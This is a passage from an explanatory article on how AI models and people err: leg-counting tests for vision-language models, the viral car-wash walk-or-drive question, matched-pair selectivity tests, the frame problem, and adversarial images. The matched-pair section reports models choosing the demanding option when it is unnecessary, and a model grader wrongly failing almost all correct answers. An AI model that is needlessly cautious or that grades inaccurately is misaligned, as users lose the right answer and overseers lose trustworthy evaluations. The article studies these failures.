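| Test | Original model | Finer view only | Procedure only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird with three legs | 1 of 10 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 7 of 7 |
| Wolf with five legs | 0 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 7 of 7 |
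| Audi logo with five rings | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 6 of 7 |
| Shoe with four stripes | 2 of 10 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 7 of 7 |
| 128 questions from Vo and colleagues' collection | 74.7% | 78.4% | 81.0% | 91.1% |

The error on the wolf seems clearly due to too little detail, and the one on the Audi logo to expectation, because the model still recognised an Audi and answered "four" when it had four times as many tokens on the logo. The cause is less clear for the bird. The procedure alone was enough in two of three runs, so the original 16 tokens must have contained some evidence of the third leg.

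Zhang and colleagues chose these pictures mainly because the original model failed on them and the improved one succeeded, so the pictures can't show how common each cause is. The 128 questions are a better guide. The finer view alone added 3.7 points and the procedure alone added 6.3, but together they added 16.4, as one would expect if many pictures require both better evidence and a weaker expectation.

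Vo and colleagues found that tripling the width of their pictures from 384 to 1,152 pixels raised average accuracy by less than three points, possibly because some models' software rescales a picture before cutting it into patches, so a larger file need not produce more tokens. The models' expectation may also have been too strong for extra detail to overcome. Still, the models did much better with logos on shoes (17.57%) than with the smaller logos on cars (0.44%), which suggests that detail mattered there too.

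### Examples in the prompt

If a model can count legs but answers from expectation instead, a few worked examples might correct it. Wang, Wu and colleagues tested this in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (October 2026), using questions about legs, colours, the shapes of traffic signs, and the direction and position of objects. Before each question, the prompt included up to 32 other pictures, such as a five-legged dog and a two-legged parrot, with the right answers.

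With 16 examples, the largest Qwen3-VL model improved by 27.2 percentage points on pictures that conflicted with expectation and by 2.9 points on ordinary ones. A medium-sized version improved by 15.1 points on the conflicting pictures and got 1.6 points worse on the ordinary ones. The examples seem to have taught the models more than how to format their answers, since better formatting should have helped with both kinds of picture.

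Wang and colleagues found that, after the examples, the models drew less on image tokens associated with "peacock" and more on those associated with "leg". Blocking the "peacock" kind of token, without giving any examples, raised one model's accuracy at counting legs from 41% to 59%, a larger gain than from blocking the same number of randomly chosen tokens. This is direct evidence that recognising the animal causes some of the wrong counts.

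The examples may also work by changing what the model expects. About half showed altered pictures, which makes five-legged dogs seem common. That would explain why the largest model became 6.3 points worse at counting the legs of ordinary animals while improving by 29.4 points on altered ones. Either way, the model still needs evidence from the picture to get the right number. The examples did not reliably help models count between 8 and 16 plain shapes, where there is no misleading expectation to overcome.

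Examples don't help every model. Vo and colleagues gave two models labeled examples of one normal and one altered animal. GPT-4.1's accuracy at counting legs rose from 9.5% to 25.3%, and to 60.8% when they also stressed that the labels were verified and warned it that the next animal was unusual. With the same help, o4-mini reached only 8.3%, and its written reasoning sometimes included doubts about whether the labels were right.

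Training on leg counting also has a limited effect. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) describes two small Qwen models trained on simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals. Their accuracy on the altered animals rose from zero to between 22% and 35%, but the improvement carried over poorly to other objects.

### Scores of newer models

GPT-5, released in August 2025, averaged 30.72% on the original seven tasks. It answered 85% of the questions about chess pieces correctly, but only 4.76% of those about legs. By November 2026, Qwen3.8-27B answered 74.7% of Zhang and colleagues' 128 questions correctly, compared with 62.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 50.8% for GPT-6 Luna. This is a large improvement, although the sample is small, mixes several kinds of picture, and is not directly comparable with the earlier averages.

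Some of the improvement may come from familiarity, because Vo and colleagues' pictures have been public since 2025. On the newer pictures in *CounterCount*, Qwen3.8-27B scored 62.1%. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on the normal pictures, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on the altered ones.

Most commercial models still get the hardest pictures wrong. Zhang and colleagues showed the three-legged bird to four of them, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra, and the answer was "two" in all 21 runs. Only GPT-6.1 Terra counted the wolf's five legs.

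Models are more likely to overlook a missing part than an extra one. Alzahrani and colleagues found that models gave the usual number for about two-thirds of the pictures with a part removed, but for only 22% to 36% of those with parts added. Overlooking missing parts also matters more in practice, because three-legged dogs are much more common than five-legged ones. A model that checks photographs of products for missing parts could make the same mistake.

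## Walking to the car wash

In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to get their car washed. All four recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) traces the question to this user's post and notes that it drew 943 comments on the forum Hacker News.

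As with the five-legged dogs, the error comes from an expectation that is usually right. In most questions about whether to walk 50 metres, only a person needs to get there, so "walk" is the sensible answer.

Opper, a company that sells access to many AI models through one interface, ran the question on 53 of them. The models had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, reports that 11 chose "drive" on the first try. Opper then ran each model ten more times:

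| Right answers in ten runs | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 |
| 1 to 8 | 15 |
| 0 | 33 |

Five models were right in all ten runs: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4 and three versions of Gemini. Ten runs is a small sample, though, and a model that is right 74% of the time would still get all ten right about one time in twenty.

Opper reported on its own test, and it gains if the failure looks serious. It sells tools for adding context to prompts, which the article recommends as a remedy. But it published the data from every run, and independent researchers have found the same failure.

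Most of the wrong answers were justified on the grounds that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that one might need to drive the car into the wash, but still chose "walk". Perplexity's Sonar got the right answer on the first try, for the bizarre reason that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In the next ten runs it gave the same argument but concluded "walk" every time.

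Opper also had a survey company, Rapidata, put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive". Wunderlich compares this with GPT-5, which was right in seven of its ten runs. It is fairer to compare the 71.5% with the 21% of models that were right on the first try, because each person answered only once, while GPT-5's figure comes from one model's repeated answers.

Of the people asked, 28.5% chose "walk", so the error is not unique to machines. Careless clicking may explain some of those answers, but 57% of the participants would have had to choose at random to produce all of them. Some people probably read the question quickly and thought only about the distance.

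### The frame problem

Jo and many commenters connected the question to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969 while working on programs that reason from explicit statements about the world. If such a program has the rule that painting a door makes it red, it cannot conclude that the door is still in the same place afterwards, because no rule covers that. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, a programmer might need close to 100,000 extra rules, nearly all of them for facts that an action leaves unchanged.

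The original problem was how to avoid writing all these rules. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) describes how philosophers later broadened it to ask how anything that thinks can pick out the few relevant facts without checking all the others. Daniel Dennett illustrated this with a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a bomb in it. The robot pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. An improved robot works through all the consequences of its plan. It has just proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is starting on the next proof, when the bomb explodes.

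Chatbots that recommend walking to the car wash overlook that the car will stay where it is, which is the kind of unchanged fact McCarthy and Hayes had in mind. The first robot makes a related mistake when it overlooks that the bomb will come along.

The car wash example also involves a second old difficulty, the qualification problem, which is that nobody can list everything an action requires. Washing a car at a car wash requires that the car is there, that the wash is open, that the water is running, and so on. *ProRAC* (2025), which tests language models on reasoning about actions, finds errors that correspond to both problems.

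The link is an analogy, since a language model does not reason from a list of rules. Logicians have found efficient ways to write down the narrow problem, but these are little help to a system without such a list. The broader problem of relevance does apply, because the model has to take the car's location into account even though the question leaves it out.

People seem to handle such questions by thinking about only a few things at a time. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) cites experiments in which people's plans fit small mental models of the task at hand. This is quick, but it works only if the model includes the right things. Someone who includes a person and a distance but forgets the car will also answer "walk".

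### How distance outweighs the requirement

A model could fail because it ignores the requirement that the car be present or because it gives that requirement too little weight. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguished between these explanations in *The Model Says Walk* by varying the distance to the car wash.

They used seven open models, whose probabilities for each possible next word anyone can read off. After the question they added the word "Final:", so that the next word had to be the answer, and calculated

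s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive s means the model gives "walk" a higher probability than "drive". An s of 2.4, for example, means "walk" is about 11 times as probable, because e^2.4 is about 11.

They did this for 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and repeated it with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. If a model treated the car's presence as a strict requirement, its curve for the car wash would be flat and below zero, because the car has to be there whatever the distance.

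Each of the seven curves fell with distance in much the same way as the same model's curve for coffee, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97, but was lower by an average of 2.0 to 10.1 units of s, depending on the model. So the requirement made driving more attractive, but distance still had a large effect. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | s for coffee at 10 m | s for car wash at 10 m | Shortest distance at which it would drive for coffee | Shortest distance at which it would drive to the car wash |
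|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.7 | 12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 6.1 | 2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.6 | 2.7 | None up to 100 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models that preferred driving to a car wash 100 metres away. At 10 metres, the requirement lowered its score by 3.0, compared with 3.7 for Qwen3.5-27B, which got the question wrong. GPT-OSS-120B was right because it only slightly preferred walking even when the trip was for coffee. The car-wash question alone would have made it seem much better at taking the requirement into account.

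Li and colleagues describe the shift as roughly constant, but that description fits some models poorly. For Qwen3-4B, the shift was 13.9 at 10 metres but averaged 10.1. A high correlation does not show that the shift is constant, because two curves can rise and fall together even if one is much steeper. The main conclusion holds either way, since six of the seven models switched from walking to driving as the distance grew, and distance should not have mattered.

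The larger limitation is that the models had to answer without writing any reasoning first. GPT-OSS-20B preferred walking even to a coffee shop 100 kilometres away, which it would probably not recommend in normal use. The format can also change the result the other way. In Opper's test, which required a reason, GPT-OSS-120B was right in only one of ten runs.

### One hundred matched pairs

A model that answers "drive" may have taken the car into account or may simply tend to choose the more cautious option. Li and colleagues distinguish these by changing one fact so that the car is no longer needed. If the trip is to buy a gift card at the car wash, walking is the better answer, but a model with a habit of caution will still answer "drive".

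They wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions on this principle. In one pair, only "couch" changes to "lamp", which reverses the better choice because a lamp is light enough to carry. Five people judged each version, and a pair went into the collection only if at least four agreed on the answer to each version and the two answers differed. The two versions differed in length by at most two words.

The score is called selectivity:

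S = pA − pR

Here pA is the share of answers that choose the more demanding option, such as driving, when the requirement applies, and pR is the share that choose it when the requirement is removed.

Suppose a model gets each version of the car-wash question seven times. It answers "drive" all seven times when the car needs washing, and twice when the purpose of the trip is to buy a gift card. Then pA = 7/7 = 1, pR = 2/7 ≈ 0.29 and S ≈ 0.71. The table compares this model with three other imaginary models.

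| Imaginary model | "Drive" to wash the car | "Drive" to buy a gift card | Accuracy on the car-washing version alone | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model above | 7 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 100% | 0.71 |
| Always adapts to the requirement | 7 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 100% | 1 |
| Always drives | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 100% | 0 |
| Always walks | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0% | 0 |

The first three have perfect accuracy on the original question, although one of them would drive 50 metres for anything.

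Li and colleagues ran ten real models on the pairs in July 2026. The last column below shows how often each model chose the demanding option when the requirement applied. It covers only the 16 pairs in which an object has to be present at the destination, as the car does at the car wash.

| | pA | pR | S | Right when an object must be present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | Not reported |
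| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 28% |

All ten models chose the demanding option when it was unnecessary more often than they missed a real requirement. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed one, so it ranked first by ordinary accuracy. But it ranked fourth by selectivity, because in 19 of the 100 pairs it usually chose the demanding option in both versions.

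DeepSeek V4 Pro scored slightly higher than the people, but the difference is well within the margin of error. The human score is also inflated, because the same people's judgements decided which pairs to keep, and the collection excludes pairs on which they disagreed.

Some of the excess caution may be sensible, because driving 50 metres to buy a gift card wastes only a little fuel, while walking to the car wash without the car wastes the whole trip. A model that cannot tell which situation it is in should therefore lean towards driving. But S still measures how well the model tells the two situations apart, and GPT-5.4 does this much worse than people.

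GPT-5.4's results show that an overall score is also not enough. Nearly all the requirements it missed were that something had to be brought along. It almost never missed other kinds, such as that a shop must be open or a service must be on offer. In one of these pairs, the choice is whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car. Averaged over the ten models, only 46% of responses gave the correct answer, "drive".

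Testing with matched pairs also changes how effective proposed remedies appear. Li and colleagues added one of three instructions to the prompts of four models: think step by step, list the conditions for reaching the goal, or break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations reliably improved selectivity, with a small gain of 0.041 for DeepSeek R1. Listing the conditions made GPT-5.4 more cautious but no better at identifying when caution was necessary. The same instruction had seemed to raise GPT-5.4's score by nine points on an earlier set of questions without close matches.

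Automatic grading can introduce the same bias. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a description of the hidden requirement and had it grade answers to the versions where that requirement no longer applied, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. Without the description, it graded all 96 correctly.

### Knowledge that models have but do not apply

A chatbot that can explain how an engine works very likely has the information that a car must be at the car wash to be washed. Jo's experiments with Claude Sonnet 4.5 support this. With the car wash 100 metres away and no further instructions, the model recommended walking in all 20 runs. When Jo then asked, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?", the model corrected itself 95% of the time. The question gives the answer away, but the model could use the hint only because it already had the relevant knowledge.

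Jo also compared two ways of helping the model before it answered:

| Addition to the prompt | Right answers in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| General instruction to act as an expert adviser | 0 |
| The same, plus facts about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway | 6 |
| The same general instruction, plus a request to state the situation, task, action and result in that order | 17 |

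The facts about the user included where the car was, but the model usually did not use them. Requiring the model to state the task first helped far more. In all 17 correct runs it described the task as getting the car to the car wash, and in the three wrong runs as getting the person there. Each token of an answer depends on the ones before it, so the model is much more likely to write "drive" after it has written "get your car to the car wash".

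The order matters for the same reason. A follow-up paper, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the short prompt that asks the model to state the task first, it was right in 100 of 100 runs. Jo then put the same request inside the prompt of a real product for coaching job applicants, which has more than 60 lines and includes instructions such as "Lead with specifics". The model was right in none of 20 runs with one user profile and six of 20 with another. One answer began "Short answer: Walk." and then correctly stated that the car had to be at the car wash.

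These results cover one question and two versions of one model. There was also no gift-card version of the question, so some of the improvement could come from added caution, though the wording of the stated tasks makes that less likely. When Li and colleagues made a similar request, asking models to break the goal into steps, only one of four models improved.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, July 2026) studied the same gap on a larger scale. Its 1,145 questions describe tasks that cannot work and include numbers that suggest a calculation. In one, somebody wants to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel and asks how many trips it will take. In another, somebody plans to start studying the day after tomorrow to improve their result on an exam that is already over, and asks whether the plan is feasible. A model passes if it points out the problem and does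 not go on to do the calculation.

The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 54.8% of the questions. GPT-5.5 passed 45.5%, and the weakest, MiniMax-M2.7, passed 8.8%. The models failed more often on questions that contained more numbers.

These rates do not describe everyday use, because Wu and colleagues selected the questions for their difficulty. Their program rotated among four strong models to test draft questions. It kept the drafts that caused a failure and rewrote the others to hide the problem better. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were among the four, so the selection probably also lowered their scores relative to the other models. No people answered the questions, so nobody knows how many of these errors people would not make. Someone in a hurry might also work out the number of trips and miss the word "funnel".

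In some failures, a model mentioned the problem early on and then did the calculation anyway. These made up 44% of all answers from GLM-5.1. Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked about the impossible part without the numbers and the story. The models correctly rejected it in 90% to 97% of cases. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but fail to apply it, a difference between what a system can do (its competence) and what it does on a given occasion (its performance).

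That conclusion is well supported for the cases they retested, but they had chosen cases in which the model had already mentioned the problem, so it would have been surprising if the model had lacked the knowledge. They did not retest the answers in which a model never mentioned the problem, which made up about 60% of those from DeepSeek R1. Some of these may come from gaps in knowledge.

When Wu and colleagues told DeepSeek V4 Pro to check first whether the tools and conditions allowed the task, the share of answers that never raised the problem fell from 43% to 5%, and its pass rate rose from 13.4% to 42.5%. The instruction added no facts about objects such as funnels, so the model must often have known them already. But every task in the collection was impossible, so a model that rejected every request would have scored 100%. Without matched tasks that were possible, such as carrying the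 sand in a bucket, it is unclear how much of the gain came from better judgement and how much from a greater readiness to object.

### Newer models and unfamiliar versions

The original question stopped being a good test within months. Research scientist Marina Danilevsky says in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* that it no longer works because "It's been learned". In Opper's later test, on a page saved in June 2026, Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude Opus 4.6 both chose to drive. Another answer on that page referred to models "that pass the test", so it evidently drew on the published results.

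Less familiar versions are therefore more informative. *BrainBench* (Tang, March 2026) includes five questions of this kind. One asks whether to walk or drive to an office across the street to return a rental car, and another asks whether to walk or sail to a dock 100 metres away to have a boat repaired. Eight models answered an average of 40% correctly. Two older ones, GPT-4o and its smaller version, got none right, so the other six averaged about 53%. Tang did not test people, and five questions are too few to rank models.

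Chris Hay, also of IBM, says the models that fail are typically small or have extended reasoning switched off. More reasoning seems to help, but not by much in Tang's test. It raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by about three percentage points each over all 100 questions, which cover 20 kinds of trick. It lowered their scores on some kinds of question.

Li and colleagues' pairs are the best evidence on whether the gains extend to new questions, because the team wrote the questions after the original had spread and finalized them before running any model. The gains do extend for some models. On the 16 pairs that tested the need for an object to be present, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro always chose correctly when that requirement applied. On earlier questions of this type, which they could answer freely, they were right 81% and 91% of the time, respectively. GPT-5.4 was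 right on only 47% of the new pairs and 61% of the earlier questions, so newer models do not always do better on this task.

Models newer than these do well on a broader test. SimpleBench has more than 200 questions about space, time and social situations, many of them trick questions. In June 2026 the top model, Claude Fable, scored 81.9%, just below the human score of 83.7%. By September, according to Tabbit, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5%. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page explains that the human score comes from nine people, who answered only some of the questions. A lead of three points therefore means little, but the best models now seem to be about as good as ordinary people at such questions.

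This makes it likely that Fable and GPT-6, which Li and colleagues did not test, would also do better on the car wash and its variants. SimpleBench does not pair its questions, so it does not show whether the models would leave the car at home when they should.

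## Do people make the same mistakes?

More than a quarter of the people who answered the car-wash question chose to walk, and several people let the picture of the Doritos bag through. So people sometimes make errors that look absurd in a machine. When researchers show people pictures that fool networks, people respond to some of the same cues, but usually much more weakly. Two people also tend to fail on the same pictures far more often than a person and a model do.

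### Altered photographs at a glance

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested 38 people who saw each picture only briefly. They altered photographs so that ten networks would mistake, for example, a cat for a dog. They also gave the networks an extra layer that blurs a picture more towards its edges, to imitate the eye. The alterations changed a pixel's brightness by up to 32 levels out of 255, four times the usual limit. People could notice the changes, but with unlimited time they generally still identified what the original photograph showed.

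Each picture appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashes of noise, and participants chose between two answers such as "cat" and "dog". For comparison, they also saw pictures with the same change flipped upside down. The original changes fooled two networks, which had not been used to make them, 57% to 89% of the time. The flipped changes altered fewer than 1.5% of those networks' answers.

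Participants did up to three versions of the task, with pets, vegetables or dangerous animals. In 61 of the 91 resulting comparisons, a participant was less accurate with the altered pictures than with the flipped ones; chance would give about 45. In another test, which left out the right answer, participants might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the answer the change favoured more often than chance, so the changes did more than make the pictures harder to see.

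But the effect was modest. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which appears to analyse the same data, estimates that the altered pictures raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points, or 0.66 standard deviations, compared with the flipped ones.

Another 50 people, given unlimited time to tell the cats from the dogs, still made more errors with the altered pictures (13.5%) than with pictures where the alteration was flipped (8.9%). An alteration designed for one photograph may cover the parts that distinguish a cat from a dog, while the flipped version covers something less important. Some of the effect seen when people only glance at the pictures may therefore come from hidden detail rather than a resemblance to the wrong animal.

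### Small changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran's team then ran three experiments with small changes to the photographs and no time limit. About 390 people in each experiment saw two versions of the same photograph side by side and judged, for example, which looked more like a cat. The changes ranged from 2 to 16 brightness levels.

In the most informative experiment, the researchers took a photograph of something unrelated, such as an omelette, and altered one copy towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some rounds they asked participants which copy looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. Someone who always chose the sharper copy would therefore agree with the networks half the time. On average, participants agreed 55% to 57% of the time. The question is odd, and people may have interpreted it differently. The other two experiments avoided some of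 this oddness and also found a small bias, but sharpness or visible distortion could more easily have affected their results.

With changes of only two levels, people agreed with the networks 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that was not used to make the changes. People would not notice a two-point bias in their own choices, and it takes about 2,400 independent answers to reduce the usual margin of error to two points. Inattentive participants pull the human figure towards 50%, but Veerabadran and colleagues consider this a minor reason for the gap.

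People can show a bias in such a comparison without misclassifying the pictures. When participants classified single pictures, they made few errors, even with changes of 16 levels. People pick up something from these changes, but a network that labels the altered omelette "cat" still makes an error that people would rarely make.

### Changes made with robust networks

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found much larger effects when they used adversarially trained networks to alter the pictures. Their 119 participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab.

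The limit was on the overall length of the change. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the largest length in the main comparison was 30. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a picture, this is

30 / √150,528 ≈ 0.077

or about 20 brightness levels per value. At that size, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original category. When the researchers steered pictures towards a chosen category, people picked it 60% of the time, where random clicking would give 11%.

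The size of the changes alone cannot explain this, because equally large ones from an ordinary network had almost no effect on people. Blending in part of a photograph from the chosen category did not work either. The result fits the theory that ordinary networks use cues people cannot see. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on those cues, so an attacker has to alter cues that people use too.

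It is hard to decide whether the participants made a mistake. Gaziv's team counted every answer that differed from the original category. But if a change gives a frog a recognisable snout and ears, "dog" may be a reasonable answer. A change of 20 levels is two and a half times the usual limit, and its length was ten times what the network had learned to resist. Elsayed's team dealt with this problem by keeping the changes small enough that people with unlimited time would still give the original answer.

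A smaller change, of length 9 or about six levels per value, still made roughly one answer in ten match the chosen category. Results were similar for exposures between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds, so looking longer hardly helped. Even so, people typically needed changes about twice as large as a second robust network did to err equally often. Gaziv and colleagues used only one network design, and changes found with other designs might affect people more.

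### Guessing the machine's label

People can also guess, to some extent, which wrong label a network has given. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, ran eight experiments with 1,800 participants. They used the fooling images from Nguyen and colleagues, as well as altered digits, photographs and 3D objects. In most experiments, participants had to guess which label a machine had given each picture. In one, they chose the label they thought fitted best.

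Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many participants scored above chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers used the same data to calculate how often people agreed with the machine.

| Task | Participants who beat chance | Average agreement | Agreement by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned image, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
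| Patterned image, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Patterned image, guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Patterned image, choose the best of 48 labels | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Match a label to one of eight images of static | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digit, nine possible answers | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photograph with a small altered patch, two labels | 87% | 73% | 50% |
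| Altered 3D object, two labels | 83% | 60% | 50% |

With 48 images and 48 labels, guessing produces one match with the machine on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches, and half of those with exactly one, as beating chance. Dujmović's team points out that about 45% of blindfolded participants would pass this test. None of the 335 people who chose from 48 labels agreed with the machine on as many as half of the images.

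On average, people agreed with the machine 10% of the time, which is still about five times the rate expected from guessing. Much of this agreement came from a few images, such as one labeled "chain-link fence" that looks like a chain-link fence. On 21 of the 48 images, agreement was no better than chance.

How often people agree with the network also depends on the other labels offered. One fooling image has a bright orange curve, and the network labelled it "volcano". Dujmović's team asked people to choose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which could plausibly contain such a curve. Over ten images with labels chosen in this way, 100 people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Another 100 people, who chose among random labels, agreed 49.8% of the time. People seem to have used colours and simple shapes to rule out unlikely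 answers, whereas the network was more than 99% confident in a single label with all 1,000 available.

In another experiment, Dujmović and colleagues used a standard attack to make their own images of static. People matched these images to the networks' labels no better than chance. Agreement was also low for images that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way, so an image that fools many networks may still mean little to people.

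Zhou and Firestone themselves doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda. They suggest that human eyesight is too coarse to detect such changes, so missing them would reveal little about how people recognise objects. Dujmović's team replies that eyesight cannot be the main explanation, because people could match only some of the same algorithm's images to a label, and networks also fail on objects that have been visibly recoloured or rotated.

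### Competence and performance

Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that such disagreements require a distinction from linguistics between what a system knows (competence) and what it does (performance). A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip but still knows the grammar. A baby may drop a toy because it can't control its hands well, not because it has no idea of gravity. Babies look longer at objects that seem to float, which suggests that they expect objects to fall.

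People and networks differ in several ways that can hide what they have in common:

- **Eyes.** People see sharply only near the centre of their gaze, while a network receives every pixel value directly. Some adversarial changes are too small for an ordinary screen to display.
- **Time.** Many networks process an image in a single pass, while a person can look again.
- **Answer options.** People can say that a cloud looks like a dog without believing that it is one. A classifier has no such option.

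A comparison can also favour people because of how researchers chose the pictures. In one experiment that Firestone discusses, people recognised small crops of photographs almost perfectly down to a certain size, below which their accuracy collapsed, while the accuracy of networks declined gradually. The researchers had selected the crops using people's answers. When another team selected crops using a network's answers, the network showed the same sudden drop, so the first result did not establish a basic difference between people and networks.

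People are also tempted to compare machines with humans at their best. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this habit of judging other minds against an inflated idea of human ability "anthropofabulation". Tests can also be unfair to language models. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites evidence that extra demands in a task can hide a model's abilities.

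One objection is that almost any failure could be excused as a problem of performance. Firestone answers that researchers can identify the limitation and remove it. For example, chimpanzees cannot speak English, but their vocal tracts might be the only obstacle, so researchers tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees and people really differ in competence.

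Firestone's main example of people outperforming networks is judging whether two simple shapes are the same, a task on which nine networks scored at or near chance. People need about six examples to learn one such problem, but the best network was not reliably above chance after a million. Better eyesight or more answer options cannot explain the human advantage, because the shapes were plain and people and networks had the same two answers to choose from.

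Even this gap may depend on the particular networks and how they learned. One proposed explanation was that visual reasoning tasks require feedback connections, which send signals back to earlier layers, but *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) reports that these tasks may not need them. The distinction matters less to somebody who relies on a system, because only its performance affects them.

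### Measuring whether errors coincide

Two observers can be equally accurate and fail on completely different pictures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) therefore compare observers picture by picture in *Beyond accuracy*. They use a measure called error consistency, which is how much the observers' errors overlap beyond what would be expected by chance.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the accuracies of the two observers. If their errors are unrelated, the expected share of pictures that both get right or both get wrong is

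e = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If o is the share actually observed, error consistency is

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e)

Suppose a person and a model each classify 80 of 100 pictures correctly. If their errors are independent, the expected share of pictures that both get right or both get wrong is e = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Their actual agreement depends on how many of the 20 errors each makes fall on the same pictures.

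| Pictures both get wrong | Pictures both get right | o | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0.60 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 64 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 12 | 72 | 0.84 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 80 | 1.00 | 1 |

Both observers are 80% accurate in every row. A κ of 0 means that their errors coincide as often as they would by chance, and a negative κ means that they coincide less often.

A difference in accuracy limits how high κ can be. If the model gets only 70 pictures right, κ cannot exceed 0.74, even if the model fails on every picture that the person gets wrong. A high κ doesn't prove that two observers work in the same way, since some pictures are hard for almost any method. κ also does not depend on which wrong answers the observers give. If a person mistakes a cat for a dog and the model mistakes the same cat for a truck, this counts as agreement.

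Geirhos's team applied the measure to ten people and 16 networks trained on ImageNet, using cue-conflict images, line drawings and silhouettes. Pairs of people agreed well beyond chance, and pairs of networks agreed even more. But κ between people and networks was close to zero for the cue-conflict images and the line drawings. A network with feedback connections, which its designers modelled on the primate visual system, behaved much like an ordinary ResNet-50.

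These networks had all learned from the same photographs, which may partly explain why they agreed with one another but does not explain why their errors overlapped so little with people's.

### The limit set by human agreement

People do not agree perfectly with each other, so it would be unreasonable to expect a model to reach a κ of 1 with them. A model's κ is hard to interpret without knowing the κ between people. If two people typically have a κ of 0.4 on a set of pictures, a model whose κ with people is 0.2 has reached half the human level.

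The difficulty of the pictures matters too. If everybody recognises every picture, there are no errors to compare, and if nobody recognises any, the answers are just guesses. In March 2026 Xu and colleagues addressed this by ranking 65 combinations of type and strength of distortion by how much they reduced human accuracy. The distortions included blur, noise and low contrast, and the pictures came from 16 everyday categories. Their difficulty score is

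Δ = (average of L for distorted pictures − average of L for ordinary pictures) / s

where L is the natural logarithm of accuracy / (1 − accuracy), and s is the standard deviation of L for ordinary pictures. In their data, L for ordinary pictures averaged about 2.14, which corresponds to an accuracy of 89%, and s was about 0.28. A distortion that lowers everyone's accuracy to 85% has a Δ of about −1.4, while one that lowers it to 60% has a Δ of about −6.2. This puts blur and noise on one scale, although their settings have nothing in common.

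Xu's team used a statistical method to sort the conditions into four groups, from almost undistorted to unrecognisable. They left out the unrecognisable group when ranking models, because people were only guessing at those pictures. They compared 31 models with people on error consistency and on a second measure. The second measure is how often, beyond chance, two observers give the same wrong answer to pictures they both get wrong.

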